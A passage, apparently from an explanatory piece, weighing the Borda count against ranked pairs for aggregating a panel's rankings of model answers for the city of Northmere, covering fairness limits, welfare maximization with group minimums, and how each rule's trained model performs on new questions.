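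A strict order can also produce odd choices, since a tiny advantage on the first criterion outweighs a huge disadvantage on the second. The city could instead set limits, such as at most 10 percent for majority violations and for near-duplicates, and at most 5 percent for the other two criteria. No rule meets all of these limits, because the Borda count is too sensitive to duplicates and ranked pairs too often picks an answer that disabled claimants like least. But the city can also change the ballot. If merging similar drafts before the vote cuts the Borda count's duplicate rate to 6 percent, the Borda count meets every limit.

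Another approach is to maximize total welfare while guaranteeing each group a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that maximizing total welfare is a linear optimization problem when people value answers by a weighted sum of features. They also show that the same framework can handle other social goals. The problem stays linear with a minimum for each group if the group's welfare is an average over its members. The city would need to estimate people's weights, which the rankings don't directly reveal.

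Before launch, Northmere trains one model on each rule's results and tests both on new questions whose answers the panel has ranked. The ranked-pairs model passes over a Condorcet winner 8 percent of the time and the Borda model 11 percent, so the 9-point advantage that ranked pairs had in the votes has shrunk to 3 points. A majority of disabled claimants put the model's answer last 9 percent of the time with ranked pairs and 3 percent with the Borda count, a slightly wider gap than in the votes. A city that puts majority preference strictly first would still choose ranked pairs, but one willing to trade the two criteria against each other now has a stronger case for the Borda count.
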